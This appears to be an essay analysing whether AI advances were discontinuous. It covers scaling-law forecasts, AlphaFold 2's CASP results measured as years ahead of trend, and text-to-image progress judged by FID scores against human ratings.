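Researchers now have far more data on loss, but they still treat the power law as an observed regularity. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), a paper on which parts of the loss follow the law, describes the reason for the law as still unclear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. A forecaster can therefore extend a loss curve with some confidence only near the measured range. The power law also does not predict whether a model with a given loss will have a particular ability.

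Along with the original curve, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computing power into larger models. That advice has needed revision because, as Gwern notes, DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied by 2022 that the large models of the time had trained on too little text for their size.

Gwern's predictions from 2022, with notes added in 2025, show how well an informed person could predict AI progress. Gwern rightly expected video and music generation to improve greatly and automated theorem proving to be close to a sudden advance. Two other abilities that Gwern expected to follow from scale have been slower to arrive. According to the 2025 notes, resistance to deliberately misleading images was not yet proven, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it is used, was not yet in practical use. Gwern also expected fully trained models of the largest size to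 gain new abilities, but did not say which ones.

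## AlphaFold 2 and protein structure prediction, 2018 to 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the sequence of amino acids from DNA, but to find the shape they need laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography, which are slow and sometimes fail. Because the sequence determines the shape, a program should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Scientists had been trying to write such a program for half a century when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy in 2020.

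Progress in protein structure prediction is much better documented than in image recognition or Go, because protein researchers had run the same contest every two years since 1994.

### The contest

According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), several groups reported rapid progress in the early 1990s, but their methods did poorly in real use, and some groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others responded by starting a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public, and give the teams only the sequences. Assessors then compare each prediction with the laboratory structure, without knowing which team sent it.

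Teams cannot see the answers, and each contest uses new proteins, so nobody can raise a score by tuning a program to an old test. One contest's proteins may be harder than another's, however, so the organisers grade each target by how closely it resembles proteins of known structure. For an easy target, a team can use a close relative with a known structure as a template. The hardest targets, which CASP calls free modelling targets, have no detectable relative with a known structure.

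The main score is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one so that they match as well as possible, then check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They count the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and take the average:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If a prediction puts 50% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and 97% within 8, it scores 78. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale: a random structure scores about 20, a score of 50 means the overall fold is right, above 80 most details are right too, and at 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from laboratory data.

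A score of 100 is almost impossible because the laboratory structures contain errors. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 contest, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about 90, because the best predictions for the easiest targets in earlier contests had levelled off near that score.

### Twenty years of slow progress

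In 1994, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random. After the second contest, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores improved over the next three contests, but mainly on targets of medium difficulty, because better search tools could find more distant relatives to use as templates. Some groups tried to simulate the physics of folding. This worked for a few small proteins but failed on larger ones.

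| Year | Contest | Best predictions for the hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | CASP1 | Essentially random, so about 20 |
| 1996 to 2002 | CASP2 to CASP5 | Some gains, larger on easier targets |
| 2004 to 2014 | CASP6 to CASP11 | Little progress, with first signs of it in 2014 |
| 2016 | CASP12 | About 40 |
| 2018 | CASP13 | Just over 60 |
| 2020 | CASP14 | About 85 |

The scores are approximate readings of trend lines that the organisers drew through the best prediction for each target, from any team.

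The plateau ended because researchers found a new source of information in evolution. Related proteins in different species usually have nearly the same shape but somewhat different sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other that preserves the fit. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, look for positions that change together and infer that those positions are close together in the folded protein.

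Researchers had tried since the 1990s to infer which positions in a protein touch from which ones change together, with poor results. Two positions can change together without touching, for instance because both touch a third. Methods from around 2010 onward fixed much of this by analysing all the pairs at once. Deep neural networks did better still by turning the noisy evidence into a map of likely contacts. Jinbo Xu's group published the first serious version in 2016. In that year's contest, the predicted contacts were twice as accurate as before, according to the organisers' 2016 overview, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*.

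University groups had introduced both the evolutionary evidence and the use of deep learning on it. Predictions for the hardest targets had started to improve before DeepMind or any other large AI company took an interest.

### AlphaFold's first contest

DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and took first place. Like its rivals, AlphaFold began with an alignment of related sequences and statistics on which positions change together. For each pair of amino acids, its convolutional network then estimated the probability of every range of distances between them. AlphaFold turned these probabilities into an energy function specific to the protein, which was lowest when the distances were most plausible, and adjusted the chain step by step to reduce the energy.

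Xu's group had also predicted distances, in a paper published weeks before the results, but kept only the most likely distance for each pair. DeepMind used all the probabilities, which gave a smooth function that a very simple procedure could minimise. It had started with more complicated folding methods and learned halfway through the contest that it did not need them.

The organisers' overview of that contest, by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), describes dramatic progress on proteins without templates. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered a program of his own, estimated the size of the gain in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He compared the leading group's average score on the hardest targets in each contest, using the average gain from 2012 to 2016 as the normal pace. By that measure, AlphaFold had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one,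 while the second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, had made almost exactly one.

Contests are two years apart, so 1.8 contests' worth of progress is 3.6 years' worth. AlphaFold made that progress in two years, which put it 1.6 years ahead of schedule. AlQuraishi warned readers not to rely on this figure, because it rests on a few contests whose targets differ in difficulty. The figure also depends on the baseline. He noted that the gain from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large as AlphaFold's, so measured against that interval alone, AlphaFold was on schedule.

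AlQuraishi's explanation for the double step makes AlphaFold's lead look like a matter of timing. Xu's group had better distance information but a simple way of folding the chain, while Zhang's group had an elaborate folding program but older contact maps. The groups worked separately, and AlphaFold had the strengths of both. He thought that without DeepMind, researchers might have combined these methods by 2020.

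### What changed in AlphaFold 2

DeepMind rebuilt the system for the next contest. The outline below follows accounts by AlQuraishi and by Lupas and colleagues, who had heard DeepMind's conference talk.

AlphaFold 2 still starts by collecting related sequences, but it keeps the sequences themselves instead of reducing them to statistics about pairs of positions. Those statistics lose any pattern that involves three or more positions, and they give a misleading sequence the same weight as a useful one. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, the operation by which GPT-3 weighs earlier words, to determine which sequences are worth using.

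The network then estimates the distances, uses that estimate to select which sequences to process next, improves the estimate, and repeats this many times. This helps with proteins that have few known relatives, on which the first AlphaFold and its rivals did badly.

The last part of AlphaFold 2's network places the atoms in three-dimensional space. The first AlphaFold passed its predicted distances to a separate procedure, which had to reconcile any that contradicted each other. DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 end-to-end, from the sequences to the finished structure, so training rewarded accurate structures instead of accurate distances.

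AlQuraishi and John Ingraham and colleagues had each built end-to-end prediction models before AlphaFold 2, but neither model could compete with the leading programs in 2018, partly because they used much less information about related proteins. Christiano would expect an invention to have cruder precursors like these. But they scored too low to affect the contest's trend, so they did not appear as precursors on the graph, a point Yudkowsky also made about Go.

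Money and staff also contributed. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the 2018 gain to a few simple ideas and half to skilful engineering, and doubted that a smaller team could have tried so many designs. Computing power was less important in 2020, as AlphaFold 2 took far less of it to train than GPT-3.

### The 2020 result

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 across all targets, easy and hard. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged its predictions competitive with experiment for at least two-thirds of the targets. Other groups scored better on only four targets. In 2018, AlphaFold had given the best prediction for about a third of that year's targets.

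The gain was greatest for the proteins that had always been hardest to predict. In earlier contests the best scores fell steeply as targets became less like known proteins, but in 2020 they fell only from about 95 to about 85. Among the targets with no known relative, 75% scored 80 or more, and about 30% scored above 90.

The result was so good that some of the assessors suspected cheating. They knew the group only by its number, 427. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said in August 2020 that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues checked using a protein from the membrane of a microbe. They had collected X-ray data on it almost ten years before but had never managed to work out its structure, so the group could not have copied the answer. One way to interpret such data is to start from a model that is already nearly right.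 With group 427's predictions, they solved the structure readily. The next best prediction had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be a good starting point.

Easy targets can't explain the result either. AlQuraishi had worried about this in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), but the organisers found that the targets were harder than in the previous few contests.

Some of the remaining disagreements may be errors in the experiments. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five of its 93 predictions. Three of the five were parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring chains can change a protein's shape, and AlphaFold 2 modelled each chain alone. Laboratories had determined the other two structures by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution, where they may move. In one of these cases, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the laboratory's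 own structure did. Crystals can also distort a protein. An assessor looked at 105 amino acids in seven targets where good predictions differed from the crystal structure, and found that 64 were near a neighbouring molecule in the crystal.

### How many years the result was worth

The trend for the hardest targets rose from about 40 in 2016 to 60 in 2018 and 85 in 2020. On the raw score, the last gain was 25 points, compared with 20 in the contest before:

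25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 contests, or 2.5 years of progress

AlphaFold 2 came two years after the 2018 result, only half a year ahead of the trend. The 2018 score was slightly above 60, and if it was 62, AlphaFold 2 was almost on trend.

This number seems too small to explain the reactions, partly because of the scale. A score gets harder to raise as it nears its ceiling, so the table also shows the remaining distance to the ceiling on the logarithmic and reciprocal scales used for AlexNet. Both depend on where the ceiling is, so the table gives each for the theoretical maximum of 100 and for the organisers' practical limit of 90.

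| Scale | Gain, 2016 to 2018 | Gain, 2018 to 2020 | Years ahead in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 20 points | 25 points | 0.5 |
| Halvings of the distance to 100 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| Halvings of the distance to 90 | 0.74 | 2.58 | 5.0 |
| Reciprocal of the distance to 100 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 8 |
| Reciprocal of the distance to 90 | 0.013 | 0.167 | 23 |

The same three scores give estimates from half a year to 23 years. AlphaFold 2 scored too close to the test's limit for the scores to show the size of the leap. The large estimates are the least reliable, because they depend on the exact limit. Most of the hardest proteins had poorer laboratory data, so their real limit may be below 90. If it were 85, AlphaFold 2 would have reached it, and the estimate would be infinite because no distance would remain.

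The baseline in the table is also questionable, because it includes AlphaFold's own jump in 2018. AlQuraishi estimated that jump at 1.8 contests' worth of normal progress. If the 2020 gain was a quarter larger, it was worth about 2.25 contests, which is 2.5 years ahead of the normal pace. Together with the lead from 2018, that would put DeepMind about four years ahead of the 2012 to 2016 pace by 2020.

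Measured against the full record, AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead of trend, by more than 25 years. Scores on the hardest targets rose roughly 20 points from 1994 to 2016, and at that rate the 25 points gained in 2020 alone would have taken 27.5 years. That would be a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. But the field had been moving faster since about 2014, so the 25-year figure mostly reflects the length of the earlier plateau.

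The gain on the easiest targets can't be expressed as years of progress at the earlier rate, because that rate was close to zero. The best scores were about 90 in earlier contests and 95 in 2020. That five-point gain, near the limit of measurement, matters less to most users than a 25-point gain on a protein with no known relative.

For 2018, AlQuraishi published a figure of this kind, "two CASPs in one". For 2020 he gave no rate but compared AlphaFold 2 with AlexNet, whose advance he thought was incremental beside it. He thought AlphaFold 2 was more like having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012. This implies a lead of eight years, but it is an expert's impression, not a calculation. Lupas and colleagues call the advance "absolutely astounding" but do not convert it into years.

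### The contest without DeepMind

CASP gives a better estimate of the lead, because more than 90 other groups predicted the same proteins in the same months. Their results show roughly where the field would have been in 2020 without AlphaFold 2.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that by 2020, groups other than DeepMind had passed the first AlphaFold's leading performance of 2018. Even the automatic servers, which must return predictions within 72 hours, did about as well as the best group had in 2018. AlQuraishi had correctly predicted in 2018 that university groups would soon make substantial improvements.

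But AlphaFold 2 was far ahead. Lupas and colleagues report that on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the best other prediction scored below 60. That gap of at least 20 points is as large as the whole field's gain from 2016 to 2018. If that gain equaled 1.8 contests of normal progress, the other groups would have needed nearly four years to catch up, and probably longer, since the last points are the hardest to gain.

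The comparison may understate DeepMind's influence. At the 2018 meeting its team explained the first AlphaFold in enough detail for many groups to reproduce it, so the other entries in 2020 drew on DeepMind's earlier ideas. On the other hand, Xu's group had reached distance prediction independently, and the technology company Tencent had also entered the field. Tencent's public server, tFold, produced one of the better predictions for the membrane protein, and 11 other groups submitted that prediction as their own best answer.

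### AlQuraishi's two forecasts

After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi called AlphaFold "an anomalous leap" and wrote that if the faster trend continued, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in two more contests, by 2022. The problem could then be called solved as far as the overall shape was concerned. He added that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. On a stricter version of the score, with distance limits half as large, the field was still far from a solution.

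Two years later he wrote that the first AlphaFold had been "within the bounds of the usual expectations of academic progress", though faster than usual. His arithmetic had not changed, but the first advance looked ordinary next to the much bigger one of AlphaFold 2.

When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed the median score was about 80, which would again mean that DeepMind had done in two years what he expected to take four. The actual score was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never thought he would see science move so quickly. He had privately expected that most targets would not pass 90 until the late 2020s, and thought this might never happen without simulating the physics.

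AlphaFold 2 reached a score of 85 on the hardest targets in 2020, two years earlier than AlQuraishi's published forecast. It was about eight years ahead of his expectation for accurate detail, but he wrote that expectation down only after the result. He also judged that his 2022 forecast would have been about right for the rest of the field, given the second-best group's results.

His forecast also shows that even a good extrapolation is of little use in forecasting progress on a problem that nobody knows how to solve. He distinguished engineering problems, where experts know which pieces they need, from scientific ones, where nobody knows how to reach a solution. He wrote that, before AlphaFold 2, solving protein structure prediction might have taken a year, a decade or a century. He had thought he understood the problem well, but he still could not estimate how long it would take.

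A lead of four to eight years fits both the other groups' scores and AlQuraishi's expectations. This is larger than GPT-3's lead on language benchmarks and perhaps slightly larger than AlphaGo's over other Go programs. It falls short of the ten years needed for a robust discontinuity, since one reasonable extrapolation of the trend for overall shape was wrong by only one contest. The leap in fine detail was bigger, but there was no clear trend to measure it against.

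### How the others caught up

David Baker's group at the University of Washington came closest to matching AlphaFold 2 in the first year. In July 2021, less than eight months after the contest results, it published RoseTTAFold, a network that used some of the same ideas and approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind published its method and code the same month, after AlQuraishi and others had complained that its conference talk gave hardly any detail.

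After that, most teams had little reason to build a rival from scratch. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), the assessment of single proteins in the 2022 contest, found no stand-out group. Most of the best teams used some form of AlphaFold 2, and many gained an edge by giving it better alignments of related sequences. DeepMind's lead might have lasted four years or more if laboratories had worked separately, but it disappeared in two because DeepMind gave its program away. The later contests therefore can't show how long the field would have taken to catch up alone.

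Single-protein scores hardly rose after 2020. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, compared the last three contests and found a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though DeepMind had by then released AlphaFold 3. The gains came mainly from fewer bad predictions. They attribute the plateau to the limits of the experiments, not of the programs. Most of the remaining low scores are for large proteins. In 2024, 18 of the 21 units with a best score below 90 came from proteins with 500 or more amino acids.

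Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, looked at the same contest and found that the best prediction for each protein got the overall fold right. Programs still had trouble with irregular stretches, proteins that change shape when they bind to something, and artificially shortened chains. For example, one target was a fragment of a bird virus protein, cut where it is not cut in nature, and most programs predicted the shape it would have had as part of the whole protein. Teams were also poor at picking the best of their own predictions.

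### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

Most proteins work together with other molecules, and the organisers added or expanded contests for these cases. Predictions of complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together, had improved little in 2020. Their accuracy rose greatly in 2022, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit directly to AlphaFold methods. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 the leading groups still predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult, probably because the two have not evolved together and so leave no record of matching changes.

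Programs also did poorly on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. In 2024, deep learning was no better than older methods, and both failed badly when no related structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that researchers have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the networks have little to learn from. For drug-like molecules bound to proteins, AlphaFold 3 did better than every team that entered, but its predictions were often less accurate than laboratory results. Proteins that switch between several shapes also remained hard to predict. None of this work explains how a chain folds step by step. AlQuraishi regards that as a separate problem, which may take five years or a hundred to solve.

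In *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), CASP's organisers say that the 2024 results suggested a performance plateau, and that they want breakthroughs where deep learning has not yet delivered. They asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3 struggled to predict, and said that those it predicted well were probably too easy. The 2026 scores are not comparable with the earlier trend, because the organisers deliberately left out the kind of protein that programs already predict well.

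The contest's conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. Its program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side, then scores their candidate structures and picks the best. The news comes from the supercomputer centre and includes rankings but no scores, so it doesn't show whether predictions of antibodies have become accurate enough to use.

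## Text-to-image generation, from GANs to diffusion models, 2021 to 2022

Researchers evaluated text-to-image programs by using a formula to compare their pictures with a shared set of photographs, rather than through a contest with hidden answers like the one in protein research. By that formula, a program that Google researchers described in January 2021 was better than OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which appeared fifteen months later. Few people outside the field heard of the Google program, while DALL-E 2 helped set off the public excitement of 2022. The measured trend and the public's impression differed more than in any of the earlier cases.

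### Three ways to draw from a caption

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a caption into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated pictures. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator classifies its pictures as photographs. A GAN generates a picture in a single pass, so it is fast. But training is unstable, and the generator can fool the discriminator by making only a few kinds of convincing picture.

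The second method treats a picture as a kind of text. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) described DALL-E, OpenAI's first program of this type. One network compresses a picture into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. A transformer with 12 billion parameters then predicts these tokens one at a time, starting from the caption, much as GPT-3 predicts words. Programs that work this way are called autoregressive. DALL-E drew 512 candidates for each caption, and another network picked the one that matched it best.

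A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes random noise into a photograph, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing else remains. The network predicts which part of the result is noise, and training reduces the average of (true noise − predicted noise)². To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, for up to a few hundred steps.

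The caption steers the process in two ways. The network receives it as an extra input at every step. The program can also exaggerate its effect, a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with and without the caption, and the program combines the two:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

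If s is 1, the program uses the prediction with the caption. If s is 3, it moves three times as far from the prediction without the caption, in the same direction. Raising s makes the pictures fit the caption better and look more realistic, up to a point, but also makes them less varied.

### How FID works

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. A network called Inception v3, which learned to label ImageNet photographs, turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. The formula summarises each set by the average of these lists and by how the numbers vary together, and measures the distance between the two summaries. For a single one of the numbers, it reduces to:

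FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

Suppose one number averages 5 among the real photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. If the generated pictures also average 5 but have a standard deviation of only 1, the distance is 0² + 1² = 1. The generator gets a worse score for lack of variety, even if every picture is convincing. The formula does not include the caption, so a program could draw perfect dogs for captions about cats, and perfect cats for captions about dogs, with little effect on its score.

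The photographs usually come from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with five short captions each. About 82,000 images are for training and 40,000 for testing. A program generates pictures for 30,000 of the test captions, and researchers compute the FID between those pictures and the test photographs. Until 2021, programs normally trained on COCO. DALL-E did not train on COCO's captions, so its score is called a zero-shot FID.

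### The record on COCO

| Date | Program | Method | FID, trained on COCO | Zero-shot FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | AttnGAN | GAN | 35.49 | – |
| April 2019 | DM-GAN | GAN | 32.64 | – |
| January 2021 | XMC-GAN (Google) | GAN | 9.33 | – |
| February 2021 | DALL-E (OpenAI) | autoregressive | – | about 28 |
| November 2021 | LAFITE | GAN | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| December 2021 | GLIDE (OpenAI) | diffusion | – | 12.24 |
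| March 2022 | Make-A-Scene | autoregressive | 7.55 | 11.84 |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | diffusion | – | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen (Google) | diffusion | – | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti (Google) | autoregressive | 3.22 | 7.23 |
| November 2022 | eDiff-I (Nvidia) | diffusion | – | 6.95 |
| January 2023 | StyleGAN-T | GAN | – | 13.90 |
| March 2023 | GigaGAN (Adobe and two universities) | GAN | – | 9.09 |

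Most of these scores agree across papers, but the older ones differ. The first two figures come from the *DM-GAN* paper (2019), whose team measured AttnGAN using its published weights. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which introduced XMC-GAN, lists AttnGAN at 33.10 and DM-GAN at 27.34.

Published figures for DALL-E's score also differ. Ramesh and colleagues showed the score only on a graph and wrote that it was within two points of the best earlier program. *CogView2*, a paper on a rival program from spring 2022, gives figures that fit this description: 27.5 for DALL-E and 26.0 for DF-GAN, the strongest program in their comparison. But *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the Imagen paper by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, lists DALL-E at 17.89. This is probably an error, since *CogView2*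 gives DALL-E 17.9 on a different measure, the Inception Score, and the number seems to have ended up in the wrong column.

DALL-E's training data included about a fifth of COCO's test photographs, but not their captions. Ramesh and colleagues recomputed DALL-E's COCO score without those photographs and found no significant change.

### How many years the jumps were worth

The next table applies the AI Impacts formula to the main events, using both the raw FID and its logarithm. A minus sign means the program was behind the trend.

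| Program | Prior trend | Years ahead, raw FID | Years ahead, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN | AttnGAN to DM-GAN, 2017 to 2019 | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| XMC-GAN | AttnGAN to OP-GAN, 2017 to 2020, as Zhang and colleagues list them | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| GLIDE | DALL-E to LAFITE, 2021 | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E to GLIDE, 2021 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Imagen | DALL-E to DALL-E 2, 2021 to 2022 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

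XMC-GAN and GLIDE seem to have been years ahead of the trend, though the public hardly noticed them. DALL-E 2, which impressed the public, was slightly behind it.

XMC-GAN's lead is calculated from two earlier points, and changing one of them halves the lead. But people also saw the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues showed annotators pictures that four programs had generated from the same caption, the annotators ranked XMC-GAN's the most realistic 77% of the time, compared with 10% for OP-GAN, the next best. XMC-GAN was an ordinary GAN with several extra training goals, which rewarded it for generating pictures that matched their own caption better than other captions and resembled the real photograph with the same caption. In a smaller version of the program, these goals lowered the FID from 39 to about 12.

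GLIDE's lead is less meaningful because the prior trend was nearly flat, which makes any real advance look very large, as in Go after its years of zero progress. The trend covers nine months in which few teams attempted the zero-shot test, and the score moved by about one point. If DALL-E's true score was 27.5 instead of 28, GLIDE's lead on the raw scale doubles to about 20 years.

The zero-shot record fell from about 28 to 7.23 between February 2021 and June 2022, halving roughly every eight months. Nobody could have predicted that pace from the first two points, which were almost level. But the score fell about as fast from DALL-E to GLIDE, and extending that line would have predicted, to within a few months, when DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti would reach their scores.

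### Why the GAN from 2021 beat DALL-E 2

Unlike DALL-E 2, XMC-GAN had trained on COCO, which gave it a large advantage in a test of resemblance to COCO. Four other programs have been scored both with and without COCO training. The training cut LAFITE's FID from 26.94 to 8.12, Make-A-Scene's from 11.84 to 7.55, Parti's from 7.23 to 3.22 and CogView2's from 24.0 to 17.7. If it had cut DALL-E 2's FID by the same proportion as any of these, DALL-E 2 would have scored between about 3 and 8 and beaten XMC-GAN.

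Part of that gain is only stylistic. The CogView2 team found that training on COCO greatly improved the model's FID, but people judged its pictures to be worse. The pictures looked more like COCO photographs but matched the captions less accurately.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Parti, tested real photographs in the same way. A random 30,000 photographs from COCO's training set, chosen without regard to the captions, had an FID of 2.47, better than any program in the table. The real photographs from Parti's own training data that best matched each caption had an FID of 17.97, worse than GLIDE's generated images. The search for matches often returned the same photograph for similar captions, which reduced variety, and photographs from the wider web differ from COCO's.

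The COCO test also did not measure the range of the 2022 programs, which was what was new about them. XMC-GAN was trained on 82,000 photographs with captions of about ten words, and Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version for each of their other two datasets. DALL-E was trained on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet, about 3,000 times as many. It could attempt "a tapir made of accordion", or a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, though it sometimes put the sweater on both animals. COCO has few scenes like these. This generality came with worse results on narrow tests, and DALL-E's FID on a collection of bird photographs was nearly 40 points worse than that of the best specialised program.

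Imagen's improved reading of captions also barely showed on COCO. Saharia and colleagues built Imagen with a language model trained only on text, and found that enlarging it helped more than enlarging the part that generates images. On COCO this language model did no better than CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on captioned pictures. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts, raters preferred images made with the text-only model in all 11 categories. The Parti team, however, found that pretraining the part that reads text helped only marginally, so Imagen's approach was one of several that worked well.

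Resolution explains a little more. DALL-E 2 and Imagen could produce pictures 1,024 pixels across, four times as wide as XMC-GAN's, but researchers computed the COCO scores at 256 pixels, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

Public access, which FID does not measure, did the most to shape the public's impression of image generation, because people were reacting to the first good programs they could use rather than the best in existence. Imagen and Parti each set a zero-shot FID record when Google described them in 2022, but Google released neither, citing harmful material and social bias in the training data among its reasons. OpenAI released only a small version of GLIDE, trained on data without people. It opened DALL-E 2 to invited users in April 2022 and to everyone in September. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion in August. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language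 Models* (2023) gives a later version of Stable Diffusion a zero-shot FID of 9.22, almost the same as the score XMC-GAN had reached by training on COCO.

### Where FID and people disagree

Several teams also asked people to compare pictures from two sources for the same caption. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first source won.

| First source | Second source | FID, first and second | Looked more realistic | Fitted caption better |
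|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | DF-GAN | 27.5 and 26.0 | 90% | 93% |
| GLIDE | DALL-E | 12.24 and about 28 | 87% | 69% |
| DALL-E 2 | GLIDE | 10.39 and 12.24 | 49% | 45% |
| Parti | XMC-GAN | 7.23 and 9.33 | 92% | 91% |
| Parti | real photographs found by search | 7.23 and 17.97 | 45% | 55% |

People overwhelmingly preferred DALL-E to a program with a slightly better FID. Raters preferred Parti to XMC-GAN by a wide margin but were almost evenly split between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, although the FID gap was about two points in both cases. DALL-E 2's advantage over GLIDE was variety, for which raters preferred it 70% of the time, according to *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper that introduced it. Nobody seems to have published ratings of DALL-E 2 against XMC-GAN, but the Parti comparison suggests that raters would have strongly preferred DALL-E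 2.

DALL-E's FID was poor because its compression step loses fine detail, which FID penalizes heavily. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real photographs and all the models' pictures, DALL-E led by about six points. On a set with longer captions, Parti also scored worse than an XMC-GAN trained on that set, although Yu and colleagues found Parti's pictures much better to look at. They called the result a "cautionary tale" against relying only on FID.

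Guidance also distorts the scores. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) reported its FID of 12.24 at a guidance scale of 1.5, because that gave the best score. For the human comparisons it used a scale of 3, because raters preferred those images. The scores in the record therefore come from settings that the developers would not have chosen for users.

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024), a Google Research paper, showed that FID can contradict human raters, can miss the gradual improvement of a picture during generation, and changes with the number of pictures. It proposed comparing pictures through CLIP, which was trained on far more varied images than Inception, with a distance that does not assume the numbers follow a bell curve. FID's flaws weaken every estimate of years in this case. It remains useful for showing large changes within one family of programs, but it is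 poor at ranking programs from different families.

### Method and scale

OpenAI ran a nearly controlled comparison of methods when Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE on the same data as DALL-E and with roughly the same training compute. GLIDE had 3.5 billion parameters to DALL-E's 12 billion, but people still preferred its pictures, so scale can't explain the difference. In one test, the team compared GLIDE with the best of many DALL-E candidates and passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's blurry compression step. GLIDE still won at least 66% of the realism comparisons.

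Diffusion models had been improving quickly for some time. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, generated pictures from ImageNet categories instead of captions. The best GAN on that test, BigGAN-deep from 2018, had an FID of 6.95. Their previous diffusion model had scored 12.26 earlier in 2021. In May their new one reached 4.59, and 3.94 with an extra step that enlarges small pictures. Most of the gain came from an earlier form of guidance, which cut the FID from 10.94 to 4.59. The pictures looked about as good as the GAN's but covered much more of the variety in real photographs, for example ostriches in close-up as well as at a distance.

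Parti shows that diffusion was not essential. It used DALL-E's autoregressive method, and a version with 750 million parameters scored 10.71, far better than DALL-E with sixteen times as many. Parti had better image compression, guidance and several billion training pictures, and Yu and colleagues did not separate the effects. They did isolate size, by training four versions on the same data:

| Parti's parameters | Zero-shot FID |
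|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The last increase in size made the model nearly seven times larger but improved its score by less than one point. The extra size mattered more on demanding prompts, and raters judged that the largest version matched the prompt better 63% of the time. Only that version wrote "Very Deep Learning" correctly on a road sign.

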